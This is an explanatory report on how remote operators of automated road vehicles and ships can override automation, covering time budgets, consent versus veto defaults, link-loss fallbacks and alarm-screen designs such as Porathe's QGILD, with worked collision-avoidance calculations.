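# Human Override Interfaces for Remote Operators of Automated Vehicles and Vessels

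## What does a remote operator do, and what counts as an override?

A remote operator watches over an automated vehicle or ship from a remote operations centre, a control room ashore or away from the road, and changes what it does when necessary. For most of a journey the automation steers and the operator has little to do. The job becomes difficult when the vehicle or ship has stopped and cannot find a way to continue, or when it is about to do something the operator thinks is wrong and there is little time to change its course.

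In May 2021 a driverless taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, tried to turn right onto a four-lane road near Phoenix, Arizona, and stopped because traffic cones stood in the right-hand lane. The vehicle requested guidance from Waymo's remote staff, and the company later admitted that they gave it the wrong guidance. The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* describes what happened next, which the passenger filmed. The taxi moved into the open left lane, then repositioned itself and blocked the whole road. It stood still for some minutes after workers had cleared the cones, and it twice drove off as a roadside crew approached. A human driver eventually had to take the wheel.

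*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Thomas Porathe, 2021) sketches an interface for a small uncrewed passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. In its hypothetical example, a ship approaches the ferry from starboard, the right-hand side, and the ferry's software decides to turn right and pass behind it. An operator ashore sees that plan on a screen alongside other possible courses and can click on one of them to replace it. Porathe had not yet tested the design with users.

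The taxi had stopped and needed an answer. The ferry has a plan and will carry it out whether or not anyone answers.

### Watching, assisting and driving

*Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a study by the British transport consultancy TRL for the innovation agency Innovate UK and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, found that standards and companies use the terms for this work inconsistently. Still, most road engineers would recognise the three categories used in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). In remote monitoring, someone watches the vehicle and can do very little beyond perhaps triggering emergency braking. In remote assistance, the operator gives the vehicle information, permission or a path, while the vehicle keeps doing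 the driving. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes over the communication link.

Remote assistance differs from remote driving in its timing. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definitions in J3016, the driving automation standard from the engineering society SAE. Remote driving means performing some or all of the driving task in real time. Remote assistance is "event-driven". A person helps when the automation meets a situation it cannot manage, but does not have to respond in real time.

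Waymo's service is remote assistance by this definition. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly arranged cones, where the car may send staff a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Staff can also request a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Tesla, by contrast, told a US senator in a letter that its staff may take direct control of a robotaxi, at no more than ten miles per hour, once all other interventions have failed, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

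Drawing a path for the vehicle falls between remote driving and remote assistance. Majstorović and colleagues count it as remote driving when the operator specifies the whole trajectory, including speeds, because the operator then does all the perceiving and planning. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had people draw paths for a vehicle in a laboratory, which they call remote assistance. It seems more useful to reserve "remote driving" for operators who steer with a wheel, and to count drawing a path as assistance because the vehicle does the steering.

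Shipping has categories of its own. *Remote Operation Centre*, a presentation by the Norwegian maritime technology company Kongsberg, lists four:

- Monitoring: the operator observes the vessel's systems and can give support, but has no control over the critical ones.
- Supervision: the operator gives high-level commands to the ship's software, which may also ask for help. One person can do this for a fleet.
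- Intervention: the operator gives detailed commands and can override what the algorithms have decided, with attention on a single vessel.
- Direct control: the operator commands the low-level control loops, such as the one that holds the rudder at an angle.

Direct control corresponds to remote driving, and supervision and intervention together roughly correspond to remote assistance. The two kinds of monitoring differ slightly, because a person monitoring a road vehicle may have an emergency brake, while Kongsberg's monitoring operator does not.

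### From sensing to steering

The ferry's encounter shows where an operator can intervene. The automation first senses its surroundings, using radar, cameras and the radio signals in which ships broadcast their position to list objects and their movements. Prediction then estimates where those objects will go. The planner, the software that compares possible paths and picks one, checks each path against the predictions, the traffic rules and the craft's limits. Execution turns the chosen path into rudder and engine commands. The automation's decision basis is the facts, predictions, rules and limits it uses to reach its decision.

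At sea the central prediction is the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance two craft will reach if both continue as predicted. The time until then is the time to CPA. Write **r** for the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** for its relative velocity. Then

time to CPA: t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA: d = |**r** + **v**t|

Suppose a vessel heads north at 10 knots. Another ship, 2 nautical miles east and 2.4 north of it, heads west at 10 knots. They will reach their closest point of approach (CPA) in 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes, when they will be 0.28 nautical miles apart, a little over 500 metres. Many captains would want more room than that in open water.

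The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions between ships, determine which vessel should make room. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that issues them, also deals with a code for autonomous ships. Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels cross and risk colliding, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and should, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. The ferry therefore turns right and passes behind the other vessel.

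These calculations assume that the other ship holds its course and speed. If its captain radios that he is about to slow down, the CPA on the screen is wrong, and the plan based on it may be wrong too.

### Five acts of override

An override is an action by an operator that replaces or blocks a decision the automation has made or is about to carry out. Operators can do this in five ways, at different points in the control process.

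| Act | Where it enters | Road example | Sea example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or rejecting a proposal | Between planning and execution | Confirming that a taxi may cross at a dead traffic light | Turning down a proposed change of course |
| Choosing another option | Planning | Requesting a different lane | Clicking on another course |
| Correcting the system's information | Sensing or prediction | Indicating which lane the cones close | Entering what another ship has said by radio |
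| Stopping or postponing an automatic action | Execution | Triggering emergency braking | Ordering the ferry to stop and hover |
| Taking manual control | In place of the planner and its steering commands | Driving the car at low speed over the link | Taking the joystick |

Correcting the system's information is the least obvious of these, because the operator doesn't make the decision directly. Majstorović and colleagues describe a system for cars that have stopped for an object they could safely ignore. The operator draws a polygon around the object, the software reclassifies the area as free space, and the vehicle continues on its own. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that under J3016, recognising objects is part of the driving task, which the automation must perform by itself in remote assistance. An assistant who classifies an object for the car has therefore, strictly speaking, done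 some of the driving. They admit that it is unclear how to classify this kind of help.

The acts also differ in how much of the automation must still be working. An operator who picks from a set of computed paths has a light workload, but the vehicle must still be able to perceive, plan and follow a path. Manual control works without the planner, but it depends on the network and on what the operator can see.

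Approval and advice are borderline cases. Approval alone overrides nothing, but it belongs in the table because the operator can also refuse a request, and the interface has to provide for both responses. Advice from Waymo's staff is harder to classify. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) states that the car's software can use or reject what they tell it. A path they propose therefore replaces the car's own plan only if the software adopts it, so the same click may be an override on one occasion but not on another.

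It also matters what the system does if the operator does not answer in time, which is called its default action. Under consent, the system waits for approval before acting, while under veto, as on Porathe's ferry, it acts unless the operator objects. The default under veto is normally to carry out the plan already on the screen. Under consent it may be only to keep waiting, which has drawbacks of its own. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dead traffic lights. The cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent staff a request for confirmation. In a statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), Waymo said that the requests had piled up and that some answers had come late.

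When a craft cannot continue and no help arrives, it should enter a minimum-risk condition, the safest state it can reach by itself. For a road vehicle, J3016 describes this as "a stable, stopped condition". For a ship, it depends on the situation. Porathe suggests that a vessel which loses its link in mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, might as well hold its course for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it would do better to check for traffic coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then anchor or hover.

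### What distance takes away

A driver in the seat has a windscreen, mirrors, the feel of the road and only one car to think about, while a remote operator relies on screens. Waymo's staff see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software detects around the car. This gives them a good deal of information, but the three-dimensional picture presumably reproduces the software's mistakes.

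Remote ship operators lose more physical cues, because seamanship depends so much on bodily sensation. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, argues that operators ashore lack the cues they would have on board and so depend more on the technology. Porathe's examples are a hull that slams because the ship is heading into the waves too fast, and a ship that risks broaching (swinging broadside to the waves) in a following sea. An officer on the bridge would feel either one through the deck.

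Communication delay matters much more on the road than at sea, and more for some actions than for others. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. For an operator abroad, the round trip needed to see something and send a command back would take about half a second, plus reaction time. A car at 30 miles per hour covers nearly 7 metres in that half-second. This is a serious handicap for remote braking, but it hardly matters when the operator is answering a question about cones while the car is stopped. A ship at 10 knots moves less than 3 metres in the same time, a negligible distance compared with its stopping distance, so the more serious communication problem at sea is losing the link altogether.

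A remote operator may also have to divide attention among several vehicles or vessels. The European research project MUNIN planned for one operator to monitor up to six ships in calm conditions. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) likewise expects one person to oversee several ships on long ocean passages. Waymo has far fewer staff per vehicle, about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars, but they only answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously.

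### Out of the loop

Even with perfect cameras and no delay, a person who has been watching a machine do the work is badly placed to correct it. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after months of monitoring. Attention decays much faster. Citing earlier vigilance research, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also needs time to build a picture of the situation. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act immediately after an alarm doesn't have that time, and so acts on "minimum information".

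Human-factors researchers describe such an operator as "out of the loop", meaning that he or she has stopped following the situation and must rebuild an understanding of it before acting. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that encodes specialist knowledge. When the program failed, people with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide. The researchers thought their grasp was poor most likely because they had gone from actively working on the task to passively receiving its results, and how much control people kept made a considerable difference. A later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), concludes that the more reliable automation becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to take over successfully.

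One remedy is to leave people part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation for this purpose. With remote assistance on request, by contrast, the operator may know nothing about the vehicle until it requests help.

Whether that is worse depends on which part of the problem is meant. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, distinguish detecting that a system has failed from understanding the state it is in. In a service that works by request, the software handles detection instead of the operator. This is sensible given what Bainbridge wrote about vigilance, but it works only if the software can detect its own failures. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, reports a June 2026 recall of cars that could enter such zones at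 speed. In some cases the system did not recognise them as construction zones, so they would not have prompted a request for help.

The operator still has to understand the situation, often without having followed it beforehand. For ships, Porathe proposes a quickly-getting-into-the-loop display (QGILD), an alarm screen that shows the situation, the system's plan, the time left and the actions the operator can choose. It is meant for decisions that must be made within one to ten minutes. He would leave anything that needs a response within seconds to the ship's automation.

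## How long does the operator have, and what happens if no answer comes?

An operator who has not been following the situation needs time to understand a problem, and speed and distance limit the time available. A car at 120 km/h covers 200 metres in 6 seconds. At 10 miles per hour, the maximum speed Tesla gave for driving its robotaxis remotely, it takes about 45 seconds to cover the same distance. Two ships 4 nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 12 knots each, meet in 10 minutes.

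The operator gets only part of that time. The craft needs some of it to brake or turn, and the alarm and the communication link use up more.

### The time budget

The calculation starts with the time until the craft reaches the hazard and subtracts everything that happens outside the operator's head and hands:

operator's time = time to hazard − time reserved for the manoeuvre − detection and alarm − link delay, both ways

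The remainder has to cover orientation (working out what is going on), the decision, and the input itself.

Suppose a lorry is stopped in the road 200 metres ahead of the fast car, and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. The car needs 93 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 107 metres, or 3.2 seconds. If the software takes half a second to detect the lorry and raise an alarm, and the link takes another half-second to carry the picture out and the command back, as for Waymo's staff abroad, the operator has 2.2 seconds to look at the screen, recognise the lorry, decide and press something. On a slippery road, where the car might brake at only half that rate, it needs 185 metres to stop, and the alarm and link delays leave the operator no time.

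For the ships, suppose that one turns 30 degrees to starboard and the other holds its course. Because their speeds are equal, the turn swings their relative motion by half as much, 15 degrees, and the closest point of approach (CPA) becomes

CPA = distance apart when the turn is complete × sin 15°

To pass the other vessel at a distance of half a nautical mile, the ship must finish its turn while the two are still 1.93 nautical miles apart, 4 minutes and 50 seconds before they would have met. The schedule must also allow a minute for the turn, ten seconds for the alarm and one second for the link.

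| | Car at 120 km/h | Car at 10 mph | Two ships at 12 knots each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the hazard | 6 s | 45 s | 10 min |
| Reserved for braking or turning | 2.8 s | 0.4 s | 5 min 50 s |
| Detection and alarm | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Link, both ways | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Left for the operator | 2.2 s | about 43 s | about 4 min |

A sharper turn could start a minute or two later, but the COLREGs require early and substantial action, so a good officer would act before the last moment at which a manoeuvre could physically work.

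At motorway speed, a remote person cannot help avoid the collision, so the car has to brake by itself. Forty-three seconds is ample for someone who is already watching that car but rather short for someone who has just turned to it from another. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite research that puts takeover time at more than 20 seconds on inland vessels and on the order of minutes on merchant ships. Four minutes is within the one to ten minutes ahead that Porathe sets for an operator's tactical decisions, though towards the lower end.

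A car can give its operator more time by stopping. From 120 km/h that takes under six seconds, and the operator then has as long as the car can safely stand where it is. A large ship cannot stop so easily, but its radar can detect other vessels from far away, so the operator can be warned early. If the alarm sounds when two ships are 12 nautical miles apart, they are 30 minutes from meeting. But many encounters at that range resolve themselves, and an operator who gets an alarm for each one will probably start to ignore the alarms.

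Some handovers need no alarm. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) names locks and berths as places where an operator might take direct control because the automation has reached its limits. The voyage plan shows those places hours ahead, so the operator can get oriented before the time allowed for taking over begins.

### Consent or veto

The choice between consent and veto matters mainly when nobody answers in time. The craft keeps waiting if it needs the operator's consent, but carries out its plan if the operator only has a veto.

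Let p be the chance that the plan is wrong, W the harm a wrong plan would do, and N the harm that comes from waiting. If a correct plan does no harm, veto is the better default when

p × W < N

If the two ships wait, they hold course until they collide. N is then about as large as W, and even a planner that is wrong one time in twenty does far better than no action. For a single car stopped at a dead traffic light, N is a short delay and W is a crash with crossing traffic, so waiting for consent makes sense. But N can grow when many cars wait at once. When Waymo's cars queued for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut, every waiting car also held up the traffic behind it, and every request lengthened the queue for the next.

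In practice, p is hard to estimate. An alarm often goes off because the software has met something unfamiliar, which is also when its plan is most likely to be wrong, so a failure rate measured over ordinary journeys will underestimate p.

The new rules for autonomous cargo ships require consent for some actions and leave room for a veto on others, although they do not use the word "veto". IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code, and Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives January 2032 as the planned date for a binding version. Under the code, the navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The code does not set this condition for collision avoidance, where action should be timely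 and the means of override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. This division roughly matches the time available, since an operator can usually take time to consider a new route but has only minutes to respond to a crossing ship.

### Always a plan

Porathe uses an air accident to argue for an operator veto. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked all three airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without speed data, the automatic flight system handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot who until then had been monitoring the automated flight. The crew could not make sense of their displays, and all 228 people aboard died.

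He concludes that a ship's automation must never pass control to someone who is unprepared. It may request advice and must provide ways to override it, but it must always have a plan of its own. He concedes that no designer can fully achieve this, because nobody can foresee every situation. Still, the plan can be simple. For a small ferry, slowing down and hovering would often be enough.

He goes further and suggests that the system could already be carrying out its preferred plan when the alarm reaches the operator. A slow answer or a broken link then causes no delay, but the operator may have to reverse a manoeuvre instead of preventing it. If a ship begins a turn to starboard and its operator cancels it, the officer on the other vessel sees two contradictory movements within a couple of minutes. Starting early is therefore most attractive when the first step is easy to undo, such as a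 reduction in speed.

The alternative is a countdown, as in an example that Porathe sketches. Another ship is coming up on the port bow and should give way. Under Rule 17 of the COLREGs, the operator's own ship must keep its course and speed, and for the moment it does. Red pie charts on the screen count down to the point at which the automation will make a round turn to starboard. An orange border shows that this is a warning and that the operator need not do anything. The operator can see how long there is to object and what will happen otherwise. The countdown ashore should end slightly before the turn begins, when a click can no longer reach the ship in time.

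The default action can be a deliberately cautious one that gives the operator time to respond, even if it isn't the best plan the software can find. Christensen and colleagues built such a system for milliAmpère, a small research vessel. When an alert comes, the software takes one camera image and marks up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on open water. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets pictures and text together, picks one or chooses to hold position. The vessel follows the choice at one knot until the operator takes the joystick or the alert clears. If the model times out or returns an unusable answer, or if the software finds no safe path, the vessel holds position and notifies the control room.

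Christensen and colleagues tested the models on 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as a diver's flag, a person in the water or a fire. Models that answered in under ten seconds did nearly as well at scene understanding as slower ones. A vessel at one knot moves about 5 metres in ten seconds, so the wait is acceptable at that speed. In the fire scenes, the chosen manoeuvres increased the distance from the flames. In a trial on the water, the whole sequence worked, from alert to human takeover. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The vessel started from rest in a sheltered harbour, and an image generator had added the hazard in half of the scenes. A loaded cargo ship at 12 knots covers more than 60 metres in ten seconds and cannot hold position at will.

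### Telling the automation how fast an answer will come

A countdown is fair only if it gives the operator more than enough time to act. Porathe asks whether that means six seconds or six minutes and finds no single answer. An officer who has followed an encounter from the bridge may be able to act within seconds, but someone ashore who has been busy with another vessel will more likely need minutes.

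He therefore proposes operator readiness levels, each with a maximum response time. The control room schedules operators at different levels during a shift. MUNIN's figure of six ships per person applied only to the open ocean, and the project expected fewer in complicated waters and probably only one during mooring. Planners ashore know about most port entries and narrow passages in advance, so they can mix this work with quiet stretches so that nobody has to stay at the highest level all day. The automation adapts to the current level.

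In the head-on encounter, the turn, the half-mile margin, the alarm and the link together take about six minutes. Adapting would involve adding the operator's response time to that total to work out the distance at which the alarm must sound.

| Operator's maximum response time | Distance apart when the alarm must sound |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.8 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | 4.4 nautical miles |
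| 10 minutes | 6.4 nautical miles |

If the software first detects the other vessel at 4 nautical miles, perhaps because a headland hid it, an operator at the five-minute readiness level cannot be expected to decide in time. The automation should then act at once and inform the operator, or call someone at a higher readiness level.

Readiness levels fit awkwardly with the IMO's MASS Code, under which operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions and should have "ample time" to become aware of the situation. The code gives no figure for either. Read strictly, the first phrase would rule out an operator who needs ten minutes. The second suggests that ten minutes is acceptable if the ship raises the alarm early enough. The second reading seems more workable, because nobody can stay fully prepared for six ships at once.

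A readiness level comes from the duty schedule and records how quickly the operator should answer, but the operator may have left the desk or be dealing with another alarm. A system that relied on the level alone would overestimate the chance of a prompt answer. It could check by timing how quickly the operator acknowledges routine messages.

### When the link fails

If the link fails, even an alert operator cannot answer. MUNIN's rule was that a ship should stop if it lost contact with its control centre. This rule is simple to program and easy for everyone ashore to predict. Porathe, who worked on the project, later argued that stopping immediately is not always wise, and that the ship should instead go to a minimum-risk condition suited to the place. In his English Channel example, the ship would leave its lane, stop, broadcast recorded messages by radio and hoist the appropriate signals.

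Porathe's objection is persuasive, and Christensen and colleagues likewise note that stopping to wait for a person can raise the risk. But choosing a suitable condition, unlike following a fixed rule, requires the automation to judge its surroundings correctly, without help, when something has already gone wrong. The MASS Code compromises by having the ship choose from a short list of approved fallback states. Designers define these states in advance, test them and assess their risks, and more than one may have to be available at any time.

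The code also calls for a separate mechanism to cut off communication and control if someone breaks into the control centre's systems. The ship then enters a fallback state until a secure centre or people on board can take charge.

For road vehicles, the effect of a lost link depends on what the operator was doing. If the operator was providing remote assistance, the car is still driving itself and loses only the operator's advice. If the operator was driving remotely, the car no longer has a driver and must bring itself to a stop, which is one more reason to keep speeds low during remote driving.

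The worst moment for a failure is halfway through a takeover. On milliAmpère, Christensen and colleagues blend the two sources of control:

thrust = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick

When α is 0, the vessel steers itself, but joystick input already has half its full effect. As α rises to 1, the automation fades out and the joystick gains full effect. If the signal is lost during this transition, the vessel goes back to steering itself, so it is never uncontrolled.

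When the link is lost, the operator's camera and radar pictures go blank and the ship vanishes from the chart. Porathe suggests running an exact copy of the ship's decision software in the control room, supplied with the same data. The copy should reach the same decisions as the original, so it can keep showing what the ship is probably doing after contact ends. Position reports relayed by other ships and coastal stations might keep the copy roughly up to date.

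Porathe proposed the copy from desk research, without a trial, and admits that it goes stale quickly. Suppose another ship at 12 knots turns 30 degrees just after the link drops, and no report of the turn reaches the shore. The copy will show that ship about 190 metres from its true position after one minute and nearly 600 metres after three. The operator's own vessel may meanwhile have detected the turn and changed its plan. The copy is useful for interruptions of up to a minute or so, provided the screen clearly marks the picture as a simulation. After that, it could mislead an operator who regains contact and believes they have followed events throughout.

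### Silence and approval

Under a veto system, silence counts as permission. But a silent operator may have studied the plan and agreed, been busy with another ship, or never received the alarm. If the log records only that nobody objected, an operator who never considered the manoeuvre appears to have approved it. This matters after an accident because, under the MASS Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whether aboard or ashore.

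Requiring consent arguably has the same problem, since a ship that holds its course because no one approved a turn has also done something that no one chose. This is a fair defence of veto as the safer default, but it does not make the record any more accurate.

Better logging would at least let investigators tell an unread alarm from an accepted plan. The IMO asks for records detailed enough to reconstruct both remote operations and automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days. In these records, a designer could separately log when the alarm reached the screen, when someone acknowledged it, and whether that person then made a choice.

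The system can also act while there is still time if the operator doesn't answer. Under the code, if nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second one sounds at the control stations and throughout the ship. The code also provides for operators to pass a ship's alerts to another workstation. An unanswered navigation alarm could similarly go to a colleague after, say, 30 seconds, while the ship slows down to give that colleague more time.

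An acknowledgement proves only that someone was there. People silence alarms by reflex, so a click two seconds after the chime is poor evidence that anyone understood the plan. Requiring a fuller answer would use up time the operator needs to make the decision. When the operator has only a few seconds, it would be more accurate to log the manoeuvre as the automation's own and to direct questions about it to the people who designed and approved the default.

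## How should alternative manoeuvres be shown to a ship's remote operator?

An operator with four minutes to answer an alarm has no time to work out alternative manoeuvres from scratch. Suppose the operator's ship ("own ship") is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship, 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, is heading west at 12 knots. They will collide if neither changes course or speed. Under Rule 15 of the COLREGs, own ship must keep out of the way because the other ship is on its starboard side. Own ship could turn right, turn left or slow down. The screen must show clearly where each manoeuvre would lead and let the operator order one with a click.

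### The crossing in numbers

Software can compare the options by their closest point of approach (CPA), using the formulas given earlier, where **r** is the other ship's position relative to own ship and **v** is its relative velocity. In (east, north) coordinates, **r** is (3, 3). The other ship's velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so **v** is (−12, −12). Then **r** · **v** = −72 and |**v**|² = 288, so the time to CPA, −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|², is 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. By then the other ship has moved 3 miles west and 3 miles south relative to own ship, and the distance between them is zero.

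If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard, its velocity becomes (6, 10.4) and **v** becomes (−18, −10.4). The same calculation now gives a CPA of 1.1 nautical miles after about 12 minutes.

| Own ship's action | Time to CPA | CPA | Where own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 15 min | 0 | Collision |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 12 min | 1.1 nautical miles | Behind the other ship |
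| Slow to 6 knots | 18 min | 1.3 nautical miles | Behind the other ship |
| Turn 30° to port | 20 min | 1.1 nautical miles | Across the other ship's bow |

Many officers would turn further than this. According to Encyclopedia.pub, ships in sight of one another commonly alter course by more than 30 degrees at a time, and a ship that slows down should usually drop to half speed or stop.

Both turns give a CPA of 1.1 miles at 12 knots, but the port turn crosses ahead of the other ship, which a give-way ship should avoid if it can. The port turn also leaves much less margin for error. At 9 knots, its CPA falls to about 150 metres, while the starboard turn's rises to 1.4 miles. An operator who saw only the CPA of each option at 12 knots would have no reason to prefer either turn.

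These calculations assume that the ship changes course or speed instantly, which overstates the CPA for slowing down far more than for turning. If the starboard turn takes a minute, the CPA is still about 1.1 miles. But if the ship needs ten minutes to lose its 6 knots, slowing down gives only 0.9 miles, and the option with the largest CPA in the table becomes worse than the turn. The operator's screen should therefore show figures from a model of how that ship handles and update them constantly, since a three-minute delay reduces every CPA in the table by a fifth.

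### The alarm screen

Porathe's quickly-getting-into-the-loop display (QGILD) shows alternative manoeuvres on an alarm screen with a fixed layout, so that operators can learn in training where to look. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) describes each element of the display.

The border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm. An icon in the top left corner identifies the problem. For a possible collision, the icon is a picture of the other ship that shows its type, size and aspect (the angle at which an officer on the bridge would see it). Mechanical failures and navigation hazards have their own icons. A countdown shows how long remains before the automation acts.

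A weather symbol combines visibility, wind and current. The eye at its centre has four versions: clear day, clear night, somewhat reduced visibility, and restricted visibility. Restricted visibility matters most for the choice of manoeuvre, because the same positions on the chart may then call for a different action. When fog hides two ships from each other, Rule 19 replaces the usual crossing rule, and neither ship can hold its course on the grounds that the other should give way.

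The system shows its analysis as text in three parts: the problem and its measurements at the top, the applicable rule or checklist below, and at the bottom the action the automation is preparing, with a button to carry it out at once. Next to the text, a chart or camera view shows own ship's intended route and other ships' predicted routes. For urgent manoeuvres, Porathe recommends a head-up view, which turns the chart so that the ship always points up the screen. Otherwise, the operator of a southbound ship would see a turn to starboard as a turn to the left.

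The clickable alternatives belong on the same chart. Porathe's 2021 sketch for the Trondheim ferry shows how they might look. The chosen route is a solid green line, other routes that comply with the COLREGs are dashed green lines, and routes that break the rules are yellow or red. Porathe does not explain how yellow differs from red. As a last resort, the operator can take the joystick and press a button marked "manual". The chosen route also carries the number 98, which Porathe describes as "some kind of certainty index". An operator might reasonably read this as a 98 per cent chance that the route is safe, but it could equally be the software's confidence that it has recognised the type of encounter.

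The alternatives can include actions on the ship's machinery as well as routes. In March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky was crossing an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast in a storm, with 1,373 people aboard, when its engines shut down automatically because of low lubricating oil pressure. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted the engines. Sheltered water was only about half an hour away. Porathe would have offered the crew an option to "defer engine shutdown", while still showing them the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures. The crew should certainly have had that choice, but it is less clear that they should have taken it, because they could not have restarted the engines if these had run without oil until they seized.

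No user test of the QGILD seems to have been published, so it is unknown how well operators would use it. The 2021 paper was desk research, done without interviews or focus groups because of the pandemic. Porathe described the 2022 layout as a first prototype sketch, with tests to follow, and it was still a concept in 2023. In the most similar experiment, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng had 32 people intervene in simulated scenarios with or without a decision-support system other than the QGILD.

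Porathe acknowledges a more basic weakness. The automation must diagnose the problem correctly before it can select the right information. If it misses the problem, no alarm screen appears. If it misreads the problem, the operator loses time looking at irrelevant information, and the alternatives it offers will probably be wrong too.

### A list, lines on a chart, or a map of every choice

In a simple case, Porathe's alternatives could be just a list of actions with the system's choice highlighted. For the crossing, with realistic allowances for turning and slowing, it might read:

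1. Turn 30° to starboard: pass behind at 1.1 nautical miles
2. Slow to 6 knots: pass behind at 0.9 nautical miles
3. Turn 30° to port: cross ahead at 1.1 nautical miles (contrary to Rule 15)

An operator can read this list in a few seconds, and it can include actions that are not routes, such as deferring an engine shutdown. But it leaves out the ship's surroundings, so it does not show that the starboard turn leads towards a shoal or into the path of a third ship.

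Lines on the chart show the path of each manoeuvre, but they show speed poorly. A ship that slows to 6 knots follows the same line as one that holds its speed and collides. Marks at one-minute intervals along each line would help, because they are closer together when the ship is slower. Lines also become hard to tell apart and click on when several options start from the same point.

*A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a map that shows the operator every possible choice at once. Each point is a combination of course and speed. The horizontal axis gives the change of heading, with port on the left and starboard on the right, and the vertical axis gives the change of speed. Combinations that lead to a collision are red, the rest are blank, and an asterisk marks the software's choice. The centre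 represents keeping the current course and speed, so if it is red, the ship needs to change one or both. The operator can pick any blank point, and an alarm sounds if they pick a red one.

The red region comes from a technique known as velocity obstacles. In the crossing, the ships start 4.24 miles apart. Suppose own ship must stay at least a mile from the other. It will come closer than that if the direction of its motion relative to the other ship lies within a certain angle of the straight line between them:

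angle = arcsin(margin / distance) = arcsin(1 / 4.24) = 13.6°

The software repeats this test for every course and speed and colours the failures red. As in the earlier head-on encounter, a turn rotates the direction of relative motion by only half the angle of the turn, so at 12 knots every course within 27 degrees of the present one, to port or starboard, is red. If own ship holds its course, every speed between 7.3 and 19.7 knots is red.

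The map also shows combinations that a short list would probably omit. Turning 15 degrees to starboard and slowing to 9 knots would just clear the one-mile margin, although neither change would be enough alone. Turning 30 degrees to port and slowing to 9 knots is well inside the red area, because the turn takes own ship ahead of the other while the lower speed holds it back. An operator who orders the port turn and then slows down out of caution would see the danger on the map at once.

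The basic technique assumes instant changes, like the table above, and a steady course and speed for the other ship. Huang and colleagues replace the instant changes with a model of a ship that has only a propeller and a rudder and so drifts sideways as it turns. For each moment t in the future, their software works out which changes of course or speed would put own ship too close to the other at that moment. The red region combines the results for all moments:

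unsafe changes = those for which |own ship's position at t − other ship's position at t| < margin, at any future t

The size of the red region depends heavily on the margin. Huang and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 nautical miles, about four ship lengths, while *An Improved VO Method for Collision Avoidance of Ships in Open Sea* (2024) proposes a way to calculate the safe distance.

Blank areas on this map are free of collisions but may not comply with the COLREGs. The automatic mode ignores these rules, and Huang and colleagues leave the operator to find an action that complies. When they simulated a crossing in which own ship had to give way, the software chose a turn to port. In the crossing above, for example, the nearest safe courses are 27 degrees to either side, and without the rules, neither is preferable. After the researchers entered a starboard turn, the software kept to it because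 turning back to port was no longer the smallest change.

Huang and colleagues justify this division of labour by arguing that people are better at interpreting rules and computers are better at calculating. That is reasonable if the operator watches the whole time, as they say an operator should. It works poorly for a ship whose operator may have been busy with another vessel, because the ship carries out the automation's choice if nobody responds.

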